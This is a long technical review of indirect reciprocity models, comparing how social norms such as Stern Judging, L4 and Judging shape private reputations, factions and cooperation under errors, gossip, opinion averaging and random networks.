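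Paradise would be much more durable if people followed a majority. In some older models of balance, a person compares an opinion with what all their common acquaintances suggest. If the person makes a single mistake in paradise, these acquaintances all contradict it, and the person corrects it. Under Stern Judging, the observer considers only one other person in each game, the recipient, so a mistaken opinion can spread if the observer has misjudged that recipient.

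### A unique distribution that takes very long to reach

Any two people are on the same side in exactly half of the configurations, so the long-run share of good opinions of others is 1/2, the same level Morsky and colleagues found for an infinite population under private Stern Judging. This share no longer depends on q, the initial share of good opinions. In this sense, reputations converge even in a small population.

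But they do so very slowly. In each game, N observers can err, and one error in N makes someone change sides, so the division changes about once every 1/e games, whatever the population size. Each person changes sides about once every 1/e turns as donor. The extra agreement left over from the initial opinions shrinks in proportion to exp(−4et), where t is the number of turns each person has had as donor, so it halves after about 0.17/e turns.

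Suppose ten people start with q = 0.8 and e is one in 100,000. After a few games, 68% of opinions are good on average, as in the model without errors. The average is still 59% after 17,000 turns per person. Anyone who changes strategy after a few hundred games has compared earnings under only one division, and whether defectors earn more depends on how even that division is.

### How L4 removes a division

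Under L4, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. This one difference from Stern Judging is enough to give paradise an advantage over the other configurations.

Start again with Ann and Ben against Eva and Tom, and let Ann mistakenly come to regard Eva as good. Four games can then lead to paradise:

1. Ann helps Eva. Eva and Tom now regard Ann as good. Ben considers Eva bad, but under L4 he keeps his good opinion of Ann. Under Stern Judging he would have turned against her.
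2. Ben helps Ann. Eva and Tom like Ann by now, so they come to regard Ben as good.
3. Eva helps Ann, and Ben comes to regard Eva as good.
4. Tom helps Ann, and both Ann and Ben come to regard Tom as good.

Ann's mistake has made her acceptable to both sides, and everyone who helps her gains a good name on the other side. A single error can therefore turn a division with at least two people on each side into paradise. From paradise, one error can at most turn one person into an outcast, who dislikes everyone else and whom everyone else dislikes. It takes a further error to get from there to a division with at least two people on each side.

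The remaining transitions are between paradise and the configurations with one outcast, and they occur in both directions. Suppose that everyone likes everyone and Ann mistakenly comes to regard Ben as bad. If Eva then helps Ben, Ann turns against Eva under Stern Judging but still considers her good under L4. The disagreement ends as soon as Ben helps Ann or anyone else she likes, unless Ann refuses to help Ben first. That happens with probability 1/N, and everyone else then regards Ann as bad.

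Even then, Ann seldom becomes a complete outcast. Suppose everyone dislikes Ann, and Ann dislikes j of the others. She starts to dislike someone she likes when that person refuses to help her. She starts to like one of the j people again when that person helps anyone she likes. There are j times as many ways for her to regain a good opinion as to lose one, so the more people Ann dislikes, the more strongly her opinions drift back toward liking them.

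Multiplying these odds for j from 1 to N − 2 gives (N − 2)!. Bae and colleagues use this as a lower bound on how much easier it is to return to paradise than to leave it. The bound leaves out the games in which Ann helps somebody and regains everyone's good opinion at once, and those games favour paradise even more. Bae and colleagues also solved the full problem for four, five and six people, and their formulas give the figures for ten.

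| People | Stern Judging: chance of either change | L4: error in paradise produces an outcast | L4: outcast who misjudges an enemy as good returns everyone to paradise | Ratio under L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 4.1% | 63% | 15 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.88% | 72% | 82 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.15% | 78% | 517 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.00003% | 88% | 3.0 million |

### Small size as the obstacle

Bae and colleagues calculated that a population of four people under L4, with an error rate of one in 10,000, spends 61% of its time in paradise, compared with 12.5% under Stern Judging. Errors cause both the departures from paradise and the returns to it, so making them even rarer would slow both equally and wouldn't bring the share closer to 100%.

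Outcasts account for only part of the remaining 39%, because divisions of two against two take up at least about a fifth of the time. In the long run, a population must enter paradise as often as it leaves, and with the chances in the table, it can do so only if these divisions are that common. Although the route out of them is one-way, they aren't negligible in so small a group because the population enters them quite often.

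In this case, reputations don't settle at one level when the population is small, and the small size is the cause. The long-run probabilities are unique for any N, but for four people they are spread over several configurations with different shares of good opinions. As N grows, the probabilities concentrate on paradise, and in practice about ten people are enough for this.

Bae and colleagues argue that the population doesn't get stuck in an even division, even when N is very large. They estimate the chance of one route to paradise, in which a person gradually comes to like everyone on the other side. This chance shrinks exponentially with N, but the chance that an error in paradise produces an outcast shrinks much faster, roughly like 1/(N − 1)!, so in the long run the population still spends nearly all its time in paradise. The estimate is only a lower limit on the chance of leaving an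 even division, and it doesn't show how many errors a large population would need to leave it.

### Recovery from a single disagreement

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, compared the leading eight by analysing how a population recovers from one error in paradise when no other error follows. Schmid's thesis (2021), *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, also gives the details. The population is certain to recover under four of the norms, but under the other four (L4, Stern Judging, Staying and Judging) it can end up permanently divided.

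Stern Judging and Judging have the lowest chance of recovery, 1 − 1/N, and take the longest. The copying argument explains why their results agree. The two norms differ only when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient, and no observer ever sees that happen after a single error in paradise. The recovery time Schmid reports grows like N log N, as does the average number of games given above. About one person is refused help during recovery.

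L4 and Staying also differ only in how they treat a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient, so the chances in the L4 table hold for Staying too. A lasting division is possible under both but extremely unlikely except in very small groups.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* extends the leading eight norms to reputations on a continuous scale. It attributes the norms' different recovery speeds mainly to how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. This judgment also separates L4 from Stern Judging.

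### How much leniency is enough

Le, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling sternness in judging a good person who helps the bad*, simulated two ways a population might mix the two norms. They let opinions settle after each error before introducing another.

In one version, everyone follows the same mixed norm. When a good donor helps a bad recipient, each observer keeps a good opinion of the donor with some fixed probability and otherwise judges the donor bad, as under Stern Judging. The norm is Stern Judging when this probability is 0 and L4 when it is 1. The population reached paradise once the probability was well above 1/N. For 40 people, the change from division to paradise was centred on a probability of a few percent.

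Equal probabilities for all divisions are therefore a special property of pure Stern Judging. Any fixed amount of leniency unites a sufficiently large population, but a small one with the same leniency stays divided. Under pure L4, too, only small populations fail to settle in paradise.

In the other version, k people follow L4 and everyone else follows Stern Judging. The difference between the two group sizes grows almost in proportion to k, and the division disappears only when nearly everyone follows L4. The followers of L4 nearly always end up in the same group, as they did more than 98% of the time when there were four of them among ten people. Slightly more than half of the others join them. By the approximate formula that Le and colleagues fitted to their simulations, 40 people, half of them following L4, would split into groups of about 31 and 9.

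The two versions differ so much because of who is lenient. If everybody is occasionally lenient, a person who helps an enemy will sometimes keep enough friends to connect the two sides. If only a minority of observers are lenient, they can't stop those who follow Stern Judging from turning against anyone who helps their enemies.

### Factions under Judging

In 2025, Bae and colleagues studied how rare errors change the mutually hostile factions that form under Judging. As under Stern Judging, only the person who makes the error can change factions, but Judging allows more possible moves.

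Fission can begin when a member of a faction of m people mistakenly comes to regard a fellow member as bad. Only this faction is affected, since its members continue to dislike all outsiders. Within the faction, nobody ever sees a bad donor refuse a bad recipient, so Judging assigns the same reputations as Stern Judging would in a population of m people. The person who erred therefore ends up alone with probability 1/m. Bae and colleagues obtain the same probability by solving a chain of intermediate states, ordered by how many former friends the person dislikes.

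Merging can begin when a person who is alone mistakenly comes to regard a member of a faction of m − 1 people as good. By the same comparison with Stern Judging, this person then joins the faction with probability 1/m, which is also the probability of leaving it again after the opposite kind of error.

*Migration* can begin when a member of one faction mistakenly comes to regard a member of another as good. The mistaken member may then change factions, stay, or fall out with both sides and end up alone. Suppose Ann and Ben are friends, Eva is the enemy of both, and Ann mistakenly comes to like Eva. Across all possible sequences of games, Ann stays with Ben in 64% of cases, joins Eva in 27%, and ends up alone in 9%.

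For three people, these rules are enough to calculate the long-run probabilities, if one leaves out errors that people make about themselves.

| Configuration of three people | Stern Judging | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| All three are friends | 25% | 19% |
| Two friends and one enemy | 75% | 58% |
| Three mutual enemies | impossible | 23% |

In larger populations, Bae and colleagues find one giant cluster and many smaller ones. They estimate that about √N people in a population of N are outside the giant cluster, or ten out of 100, but this assumes that every outsider is alone. A more detailed calculation in the same paper, which allows for larger clusters outside the giant one, gives a giant cluster of only about 50 people out of 100.

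Comparing arrivals with departures also suggests that √N is too low. In the time it takes each opinion to go wrong once, the members of a cluster of 90 make 90 × 89 errors about one another. Each error leads to a departure with probability 1/90, which makes 89 departures on average. In the same time, ten people who are each alone make 900 errors about members of the cluster. Each of these leads to an arrival with probability 1/91, which makes about ten arrivals. The cluster would therefore lose about nine people for each one it gained.

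The long-run distribution of cluster sizes doesn't depend on how the population started, because errors can eventually take it from any configuration to any other. Without errors, the initial opinions affect the cluster sizes. When few opinions were good at first in the simulations by Isagozawa and colleagues, the sizes roughly followed a power law, with many very small clusters and a few much larger ones.

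### Why factions merge under Staying

A population under Staying can get stuck in the same factions as under Judging, but errors lead it to paradise, where everyone regards everyone as good. This happens because observers who consider a donor good keep that opinion when the donor helps someone they consider bad.

Suppose Ann mistakenly comes to like Eva, who belongs to another faction. Ann helps Eva, and Eva's whole faction now regards Ann as good. Ann's own faction considers Eva bad, so it doesn't change its opinion of Ann, and both factions now like her. Whenever a member of either faction helps Ann, the other faction comes to regard that person as good. One error can thus unite the two factions. Under Judging, Ann's friends would have turned against her as soon as she helped Eva, so at most one person could have changed factions.

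These results require errors that can overturn any verdict. In the model of Hilbe and colleagues, observers only misperceive the deed, mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Under both Judging and Staying, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whichever of the two the observer sees. So if everyone regards everyone as bad, themselves included, misperceptions can never produce a good reputation. Schmid notes that populations under Staying can't escape from such a start. The distinction between these two kinds of error also decided whether the all-bad state was permanent under public assessment.

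### Failed help and missed games

If a donor means to help but fails because of an action error, all observers see a refusal. Under Stern Judging, this reverses the copied column but doesn't create a new pattern. Once the population has divided into two sides, action errors therefore can't move anyone from one side to the other, however frequent they are. With action errors alone, each division has its own stationary distribution, and the effect of the initial opinions never disappears.

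Isagozawa and colleagues found results consistent with this when they simulated populations of 100, 200 and 400 under Stern Judging, with intended help failing at various rates. Two groups still formed, with identical opinions within each group and opposite opinions between them. But the groups no longer helped only their own members, because a donor who fails to help a friend becomes bad to the friend's group and good to the other. The donor usually regains their former reputation the next time they act as donor. If help fails 10% of the time and the groups have 70% and 30% of the population, about 6% of people are in this situation at any moment, regardless of N. In the simulations, group exclusivity also fell in proportion to the error rate, at the same pace for all three population sizes.

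Missed games can create new patterns as fast as copying removes them. Someone who misses a game keeps their old opinion of the donor, while everyone else revises theirs. The donor's new column is then a mixture of two columns and may have a new pattern.

Isagozawa and colleagues found that the outcome then depended on the initial state, even with the same norm and the same initial share of good opinions. If people began in two complete groups, missed games changed nothing, because each game would only have confirmed the opinions people already held. If they began with random opinions, the groups were imperfect or didn't form at all. With 100 people, each of whom missed 1% of games, two groups were recognizable after 20,000 games but still had flaws. In larger populations, even fewer missed games disturbed the groups.

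In principle, a finite population without errors will still freeze eventually, because a long run of games that everybody sees is always possible. But the chance that all N people see a particular game shrinks exponentially with N, so this guarantee has little practical value for a large population. When help sometimes failed as well, the two kinds of initial state led to the same result after many games.

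Under Judging, when people missed games, the groups stayed completely exclusive but were smaller and more numerous, and a lower share of opinions were good once opinions stopped changing. When attempts to help failed instead, the groups remained visible, but some people regarded members of other groups as good. When both errors occurred, the groups broke up.

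## Frequent errors, independent observers and the exchange of opinions

Under Stern Judging with private opinions, half of all opinions are good both on a complete graph with very rare errors and in the infinite-population model, but the opinions are distributed differently. On the complete graph, people nearly always form two hostile groups. In the infinite-population model, no groups form because two people's opinions of a third are independent.

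The results differ because the two analyses take two limits in opposite orders. Bae and colleagues keep the population size fixed and let the error rate shrink to zero, while Morsky and colleagues keep the error rate fixed and let the population grow. A short calculation using a real population's size and error rate determines which result describes it better.

### When the two groups dissolve

Suppose that everyone watches every game. For two observers i and j, the product σ_ik σ_jk is +1 if they agree about a person k and −1 if they disagree. If there are two hostile groups, i and j agree about everyone if they belong to the same group and about nobody otherwise. Without groups, knowing that they agree about one person doesn't help predict whether they agree about another.

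Each game copies both observers' opinions of the recipient to the donor, and reverses both if the donor refuses or fails to help, so the product is copied unchanged. Only an assessment error can alter it. An observer assigns the right sign with probability 1 − e and the wrong one with probability e, which multiplies the opinion by 1 − 2e on average. For two observers who err independently, the average factor is

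m = (1 − 2e)².

On average, the donor's product therefore equals the recipient's multiplied by m. Repeated multiplication by m brings the average product to zero, so in the long run two observers agree about any given person half the time.

Let ρ be the correlation between the products for two different people, k and l. It is 1 if there are two perfect groups and 0 if all opinions are independent. Consider the moment just after k has been the donor. With probability 1/(N − 1) the recipient was l, and the correlation is then m. Otherwise the recipient was a third person, and the correlation is mρ. In the long run ρ stays constant, so

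ρ = m[1 + (N − 2)ρ]/(N − 1),

and therefore

ρ = m/[1 + (1 − m)(N − 2)].

Since 1 − m equals 4e(1 − e), this is roughly 1/(1 + 4eN) when errors are infrequent.

Tracing two columns backwards through the games gives the same formula for ρ. Each time one of them is found to be a copy, it was copied from the other with probability 1/(N − 1), so on average N − 1 copyings separate the two. Each copying multiplies the correlation by m, and averaging over the possible numbers of copyings gives ρ. The term 4eN arises because there are about N copyings, and each removes a fraction 4e of the correlation.

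| People | ρ for e = 0.1% | ρ for e = 1% | ρ for e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A population counts as small here if N is much smaller than 1/(4e), which is 250 people at an error rate of 0.1% and five at 5%. If N grows while e shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the correlation approaches a value between 0 and 1, and neither limiting result applies.

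The number of people about whom i and j agree follows a random walk like the one for public reputations, so its exact distribution can also be calculated. Among 50 people with an error rate of 0.1%, two observers agree about everybody or about nobody 66% of the time. At 5%, they typically agree about 17 to 33 of the 50. Among 10 people with an error rate of 5%, which is an intermediate case, every number from 0 to 10 has a probability of about 9%.

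The two groups therefore survive far more errors than the analysis of rare errors allowed for. That analysis required e to be well below 1/N³, but the groups remain recognizable as long as e is well below 1/(4N). For 100 people, these limits are one in a million and one in 400.

Frequent errors also bring the share of good opinions to 1/2 much sooner. Suppose everyone starts out liking everyone, e is 5% and help never fails. The initial agreement then shrinks by a factor m with each turn a person takes as donor. The share of good opinions falls to 0.6 after about nine turns per person, regardless of population size. With one observer per game, the same fall takes hundreds of turns per person in a population of 100.

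### How widely each person is liked

Many models of private opinions let everyone watch every game, as here, but such a simple calculation doesn't work for most norms. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, by Yuma Fujimoto and Hisashi Ohtsuki, instead approximates the distribution of goodness, the share p of the population that regards a person as good.

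Under Stern Judging, if a donor helps a recipient with goodness p, the people who like the recipient come to like the donor, apart from errors. The donor's new goodness is then e + (1 − 2e)p on average. If the donor refuses, it is 1 − e − (1 − 2e)p on average. In both cases, the donor's average goodness is 1 − 2e times as far from 1/2 as the recipient's. Repeated games therefore bring everyone's goodness close to 1/2.

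In a finite population, some variation remains because the number of errors differs from game to game. These differences add e(1 − e)/N to the variance of goodness, while the variance that comes from the recipients shrinks by a factor (1 − 2e)². At equilibrium, the variance V satisfies

V = e(1 − e)/N + (1 − 2e)²V,

so V = 1/(4N). The error rate cancels out, because more frequent errors create more variation but also remove old variation faster.

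Fujimoto and Ohtsuki approximate the distribution by a bell curve with this mean and variance. Other norms need several bell curves, one for each typical history. Under Simple Standing, for example, almost everybody likes a donor who has just helped someone. A donor who refuses to help one of these popular people becomes very unpopular, while one who refuses to help an unpopular person becomes fairly popular again.

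The next table gives the centres of the largest bell curves when both error rates are 10%. The percentages and averages follow from the paper's formulas.

| Norm | Goodness at the main peaks (share of people) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 0.50 (100%) | 0.50 |
| Simple Standing | 0.90 (71%), 0.18 (13%), 0.76 (10%) | 0.77 |
| Scoring | 0.90 (50%), 0.10 (50%) | 0.50 |
| Shunning | 0.10 (80%), 0.18 (14%), 0.24 (4%) | 0.12 |

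Scoring has a higher average here than in the model of Morsky and colleagues because action errors in this model can also turn a refusal into help.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested the approximation by simulating 500 people with these error rates. They let each person play about 100 turns as donor and then averaged 1,000 snapshots of the population. The curves fit the simulated distributions closely for all four norms.

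However, the distribution of goodness can't show whether a population under Stern Judging has split into groups. Reversing all relations between one person and everybody else leaves the rules of the model unchanged. So in the long run, other people's opinions of any one person are exactly like independent tosses of a fair coin, for every population size and every positive rate of assessment errors. Two hostile groups would produce the same bell curve over a long enough period.

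In a single snapshot of a population that has split 60 to 40, everyone has a goodness of either 0.6 or 0.4. The simulated population of 500 had no such groups, because ρ is only 0.004 at its size and error rate.

### Norms that absorb errors

Under Stern Judging, errors push the share of good opinions down to 1/2, while under Simple Standing most opinions remain good. Hilbe and colleagues' analysis of a single disagreement explains this difference. At the start, person 1 mistakenly regards person 2 as bad, all other opinions in the population are good, and everybody watches every later game without error.

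In Schmid's proofs, all the people other than person 1 share the same opinions throughout and continue to like one another. The state of the population therefore depends only on how many of the others person 1 likes and whether they like person 1. This reduces the number of configurations from 2 to the power N² to 2N, which makes it possible to calculate or bound the recovery time for each norm.

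The table lists the three verdicts on which the leading eight differ, all of which concern a bad recipient. The recovery time is the average number of games until the population returns to paradise, counting only the cases where it does. The last column gives the share of opinions among followers of each norm that were good in simulations with frequent errors.

| Norm | Good donor helps | Bad donor helps | Bad donor refuses | Chance of recovery | Recovery time grows like | Good opinions with frequent errors |
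|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 1 | N | 88% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | 1 | N | 90% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | at least 1 − 2/(N − 1)! | N | 87% |
| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad | at least 1 − 2/(N − 1)! | N | 86% |
| L2 | bad | good | bad | 1 | N log N | 57% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 1 | N log N | 65% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | 1 − 1/N | N log N | 50% |
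| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad | 1 − 1/N | N log N | 0% |

The simulated populations had 30 norm followers, 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 unconditional defectors. Bystanders missed 10% of games, and observers mistook help for refusal or refusal for help 5% of the time.

The fast norms differ from the slow ones in the first verdict. Under L1 and Simple Standing, person 2 regains person 1's good opinion by helping anyone. In a population of 100, recovery takes between 99 and 107 games on average, or about one turn as donor per person. Under L4 and Staying, person 2 must help someone whom person 1 likes, and person 1 likes nearly everyone.

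Under the other four norms, person 1 also turns against anyone who helps person 2. Under Stern Judging, the number of disagreements is as likely to rise as to fall, so it follows a fair random walk until it reaches one of the two ends. If the population recovers, this takes

N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) − N

games on average, or 419 games for 100 people.

Under L2 and L5, the walk is almost equally likely to move towards agreement or away from it while person 1 dislikes only a few people. But person 1 forgives a disliked person who helps another disliked person, so the tendency to return to agreement grows with the number of people person 1 dislikes. This tendency guarantees a recovery, though a slow one.

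When errors are frequent, a population never has time to recover from one before the next occurs. With 100 observers and an error rate of 5%, each game produces five new errors on average. The amount of disagreement then depends on how many further disagreements each error causes before it disappears. Under the four fast norms, most errors disappear at the next turn of the person concerned, so only a small share of opinions is wrong at any time. Under Stern Judging, nothing reduces the average number of disagreements an error leaves behind, and these disagreements accumulate until half of all opinions are bad.

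Finer reputation scores can prevent this accumulation. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each observer keeps a score for every person, for example from −5 to 5. The observer adds a point for each act they approve of, subtracts one for each act they disapprove of, and regards anyone with a score of at least zero as good. A person with a score of 5 therefore keeps a good reputation even if an observer misjudges them several times in a row.

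With scores from −3 to 3, recovery from a single disagreement took a number of games proportional to N under all eight norms. The mathematical analysis also shows that recovery is no less likely and takes no longer than with only two grades. In simulations, four of the norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of actions.

Finer scores don't guarantee a unique outcome, however. Schmid and colleagues found two very stable configurations when followers of Judging shared a population with unconditional cooperators and defectors. The followers of Judging thought well of one another in both configurations, but regarded the unconditional cooperators as mostly good in one and bad in the other.

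### How much people need to agree

People can also reduce disagreement by watching the same games or by talking to each other. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares these possibilities using g, the share of good opinions, and h_G, the chance that a second person regards someone as good if the first person does. This chance is g₂/g, where g₂ is the pair variable of Morsky and colleagues. When opinions are independent, h_G equals g, and it rises to 1 when everyone shares the same opinions.

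Because of assessment errors, both numbers have unique long-run averages, which depend on who watches each game. Under Simple Standing, if help never fails and the assessment error rate e is small, the share of bad opinions is about √e when a single observer watches each game, 2e when everyone watches, and e when everyone shares one opinion. With an error rate of 2%, the shares are roughly 13%, 4% and 2%.

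Having everyone watch the same games doesn't help under Stern Judging. When Murase and Hilbe simulated 100 people who all watched every game with an error rate of 2%, h_G was about 0.98 under Simple Standing but 0.5 under Stern Judging. They suggest that opinions synchronize more easily in smaller populations, and that this may limit the size of groups that can cooperate. But under Stern Judging with everyone watching, two people agree about a third person only half the time, whatever the size of the group. In a smaller group, whether they agree about one person is only a better guide to whether they agree about others.

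The value of h_G determines whether a norm can resist other ways of acting. Suppose Alice decides whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. If opinions are independent, Alice can't infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, so she can't improve her reputation by treating good and bad recipients differently. Either always helping or always refusing then earns her at least as much as discriminating. Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable in this case, although some norms may survive in a mixture with unconditional cooperators.

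This argument uses long-run average payoffs, which g and h_G are enough to determine. Neither number describes the payoffs people compare during a single division, which can persist under Stern Judging when errors are very rare.

### Gossip under Stern Judging

Murase and Hilbe also apply their framework to a model of gossip by Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin. Each person first judges everyone else from separately chosen games, so opinions begin as independent. People then exchange opinions: again and again, one person adopts another's opinion of a third. This leaves the expected share of good opinions unchanged but makes people agree more. After gossip of duration τ,

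1 − h_G = (1 − g)e^(−τ).

In e^(−τ), e is the base of the natural logarithm, not the error rate. The chance that two people disagree about someone is 2g(1 − h_G), so gossip multiplies it by e^(−τ).

Under Stern Judging, a donor comes out good if the donor and the observer agree about the recipient and the observer makes no error, or if they disagree and the observer errs. If help never fails, the equilibrium condition is therefore

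g = 1 − e − 2(1 − 2e)g(1 − g)e^(−τ).

This equation is quadratic, and there is again exactly one equilibrium, by the same argument as for public assessment. The solutions for an error rate of 2% are as follows.

| Gossip duration τ | Disagreement removed | Good opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 66% |
| 1 | 63% | 94% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |

As the error rate approaches zero, the share of good opinions approaches e^τ/2 for gossip duration τ up to a threshold of ln 2, or about 0.69, and 100% for longer gossip. People must therefore settle half of their disagreements by gossip before almost everyone can have a good reputation.

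Stern Judging can become stable with much less gossip. If the benefit of help is five times its cost and the error rate is 2%, the critical duration is only 0.11. At that duration, gossip removes about a tenth of all disagreement and only 56% of opinions are good, but a Discriminator earns more than someone who follows any other action rule.

In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, a central institution replaces gossip by assessing everyone and broadcasting its verdicts. With a single judge who errs 2% of the time, 98% of Discriminators are in good standing under Stern Judging, compared with about 4% of rare defectors. The institution can also have several members and declare a person good if enough of them agree.

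### Consensus by averaging

Gossip in the previous model passes on opinions that are either good or bad. Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, instead let opinions take any value from 0 to 1. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion of someone with a weighted average of everyone's opinions of that person. If m_kj is person k's opinion of person j, and w_ik is the weight that person i gives to k's opinion, then i's new opinion of j is

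w_i1 m_1j + w_i2 m_2j + … + w_iN m_Nj.

They prove that repeated averaging brings everyone to the same opinion of each person, and that this opinion is the average of the initial ones. The proof requires fixed weights that satisfy these conditions:

- No weight is negative, and the weights that each person gives to all opinions add up to 1.
- The weights that each person's opinion receives also add up to 1.
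- Everyone's opinion can influence everyone else's, directly or through other people.
- Influence doesn't travel in a fixed cycle. Two people who completely adopted each other's opinion every time would swap opinions forever.

Suppose Dana's opinion of Ravi is 0, while Ravi's and Olga's opinions of him are 1. In each round, each person gives a weight of one half to their own opinion and one quarter to each of the other two. After one round, Dana's opinion is 0.5 and Ravi's and Olga's are 0.75. After two rounds, the values are 0.625 and 0.6875. Each opinion's distance from the average, 2/3, shrinks to a quarter of its previous size in each round.

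The second condition ensures that every initial opinion counts equally, but it isn't necessary for agreement. If Dana's opinion received more weight than the others', the three would still reach a consensus, though it would be closer to her initial opinion than the simple average is.

### Agreement on a mediocre reputation

The theorem assumes that people only average their opinions and play no new games. Mun and colleagues therefore also study a model in which people alternate between averaging and judging new games. Donors in this model can help to any degree between 0 and 1, and each norm has a continuous version that gives the usual verdicts at the two extremes.

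Mun and colleagues analyse small deviations from a state in which all opinions are equal. Averaging opinions makes disagreements about the same person disappear faster but leaves deviations that everyone shares unchanged. Disagreements also disappeared faster with averaging in simulations of 50 people under Simple Standing who started close to full cooperation.

The level at which opinions settle doesn't depend on averaging, only on the norm:

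| Norm | Common opinion in the long run |
|---|---|
| L1, L3 (Simple Standing), L4 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.65 |
| L5 | 0.62 |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 0.50 |
| L7 (Staying) | any level |
| L8 (Judging) | 0 |

As before, the norms with full cooperation all belong to the group under which a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. Staying is also in this group, but every common opinion is an equilibrium under Staying, so communication can lead to agreement without leading to a unique level. For Stern Judging and Judging, Mun and colleagues conclude from numerical results that the equilibrium is stable.

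Stern Judging remains at 1/2 here even if everybody agrees completely. If everyone's opinion of everyone is m, donors help to the degree m, and the next common opinion is

1 − 2m + 2m².

This expression equals m at 1 and at 1/2, but a small deviation from 1 roughly doubles in each round. If all opinions start at 0.99, they fall to about 0.50 within eight rounds. With only two grades, by contrast, people who agree must regard a recipient as either good or bad, so under Stern Judging every donor knows which action earns a good reputation. Agreement therefore restores cooperation under this norm only if people agree that a recipient is clearly good or clearly bad.

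Averaging can also fail to produce agreement if people choose whom to listen to. Mun and colleagues point out that weights might depend on the opinions being exchanged, and that a person could then be widely admired in one part of the population and despised in the rest. If two hostile groups each listened only to their own members, no opinion could pass between them, and each would reach its own consensus.

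## Random networks in which opinions freeze or never settle

Two hostile groups that listen only to their own members are an extreme case of a common situation, in which people know and observe only some of the others. In their 2021 study of networks, Oishi and colleagues assumed that any two people know each other with probability p, independently of all other pairs, and that nobody gains or loses acquaintances. (Mathematicians call this an Erdős–Rényi random graph.)

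In each game, a random pair of acquaintances play, one as donor and the other as recipient, so people with many acquaintances play more often. The donor, the recipient and everyone who knows both observe the game. All observers follow Stern Judging and make no errors. Each initial opinion is equally likely to be good or bad.

If p is 1, the network is the complete graph, and the population splits into two permanent groups. Opinions also freeze quickly if p is very small or extremely close to 1. For most values in between, opinions keep changing, even though every network has configurations in which they would stop.

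### How the simulations measured freezing

Oishi and colleagues recorded how many games it took for all opinions to freeze. They ran 100 populations for each setting, each for up to ten million games. Their averages include only the runs that froze by then, so they understate the typical time wherever some runs were still active. Even so, for middle values of p, the average rose steeply with small increases in N.

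They also measured how far each population was from freezing. In a frozen state, σ_ij · σ_ik · σ_jk is +1 for any three people who all know one another. Each such triangle has six of these products, one for each order of the three people, because two people can have different opinions of each other. The measure, called "imbalance", is 1 minus the average of these products over all triangles. It is 0 if every triangle is balanced and about 1 if opinions are random.

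Each population of N people first played 5N² games, and the researchers then measured its imbalance 100 times before game 10N². In the largest population, which had 400 people, they took these measurements between 2,000 and 4,000 turns as donor per person. They averaged the results over 50 runs at this size and 100 runs for populations of up to 200.

The imbalance was zero in very sparse and very dense networks and rose steeply in between. The active range widens as the population grows. Its lower limit is at a value of p near 1/√N, and its upper limit is where 1 − p is near 1/N. (One sentence in the paper has the inequality for dense networks the wrong way round. Opinions freeze when N(1 − p) is small, not when it is large.)

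### Acquaintances who miss a game

A four-person example shows why a missing link can keep opinions changing. Suppose Ann, Ben, Eva and Tom all know one another, except that Ben and Tom have never met. Ben and Eva dislike each other, and all other opinions are good.

1. Ann helps Ben. Eva dislikes Ben, so she turns against Ann. Tom doesn't know Ben, so he misses the game and still likes Ann.
2. Ann helps Tom. Eva likes Tom, so she regards Ann as good again. Ben misses this game.

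Every opinion is now back where it started, so the same two games can happen again. The first game balances three of the six products in the triangle of Ann, Ben and Eva but unbalances three of the six in the triangle of Ann, Eva and Tom, and the second game does the reverse.

Because Tom misses the first game, Ann's new column in the opinion matrix mixes Ben's column with her own old one. This mixing can create new patterns, as can happen when people miss games at random, so the copying argument that guarantees two groups on a complete graph no longer applies.

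These four people's opinions would still freeze fairly soon. For example, if Eva refuses Ann after the first game and Tom then refuses Eva, everyone ends up opposed to Eva. But in a larger network, Ann and Eva may share many acquaintances who don't know Ben. Each time Eva changes her mind about Ann, she disturbs every triangle the two of them form with one of those acquaintances.

Oishi and colleagues call someone in Tom's position a non-observing neighbour: a person who knows the donor and an observer but not the recipient. (Their main text swaps the donor and the recipient in this definition, but their derivation has them the right way round.) Each outsider to a triangle knows both the donor and the observer with probability p², and doesn't know the recipient with probability 1 − p. In a large population, the average number of non-observing neighbours per triangle is therefore

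λ = Np²(1 − p).

In the simulations, imbalance rose steeply as λ passed 1. The next table applies this test to a population of 100.

| p | Acquaintances per person | λ | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.24 | opinions freeze |
| 0.2 | 20 | 3.2 | opinions keep changing |
| 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 | opinions keep changing |
| 0.9 | 89 | 8.1 | opinions keep changing |
| 0.995 | 98.5 | 0.50 | opinions freeze, though perhaps slowly |

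λ is small in sparse networks because few people know both the donor and the observer, and in dense networks because nearly everyone who knows the donor also knows the recipient.

Oishi and colleagues also write that in a population of 100 the imbalance stays positive whenever p is between 0.01 and 0.99. The limit of 0.01 is probably too low, because even at p = 0.05 the network has only about 20 triangles, and about half of them share no link with another triangle.

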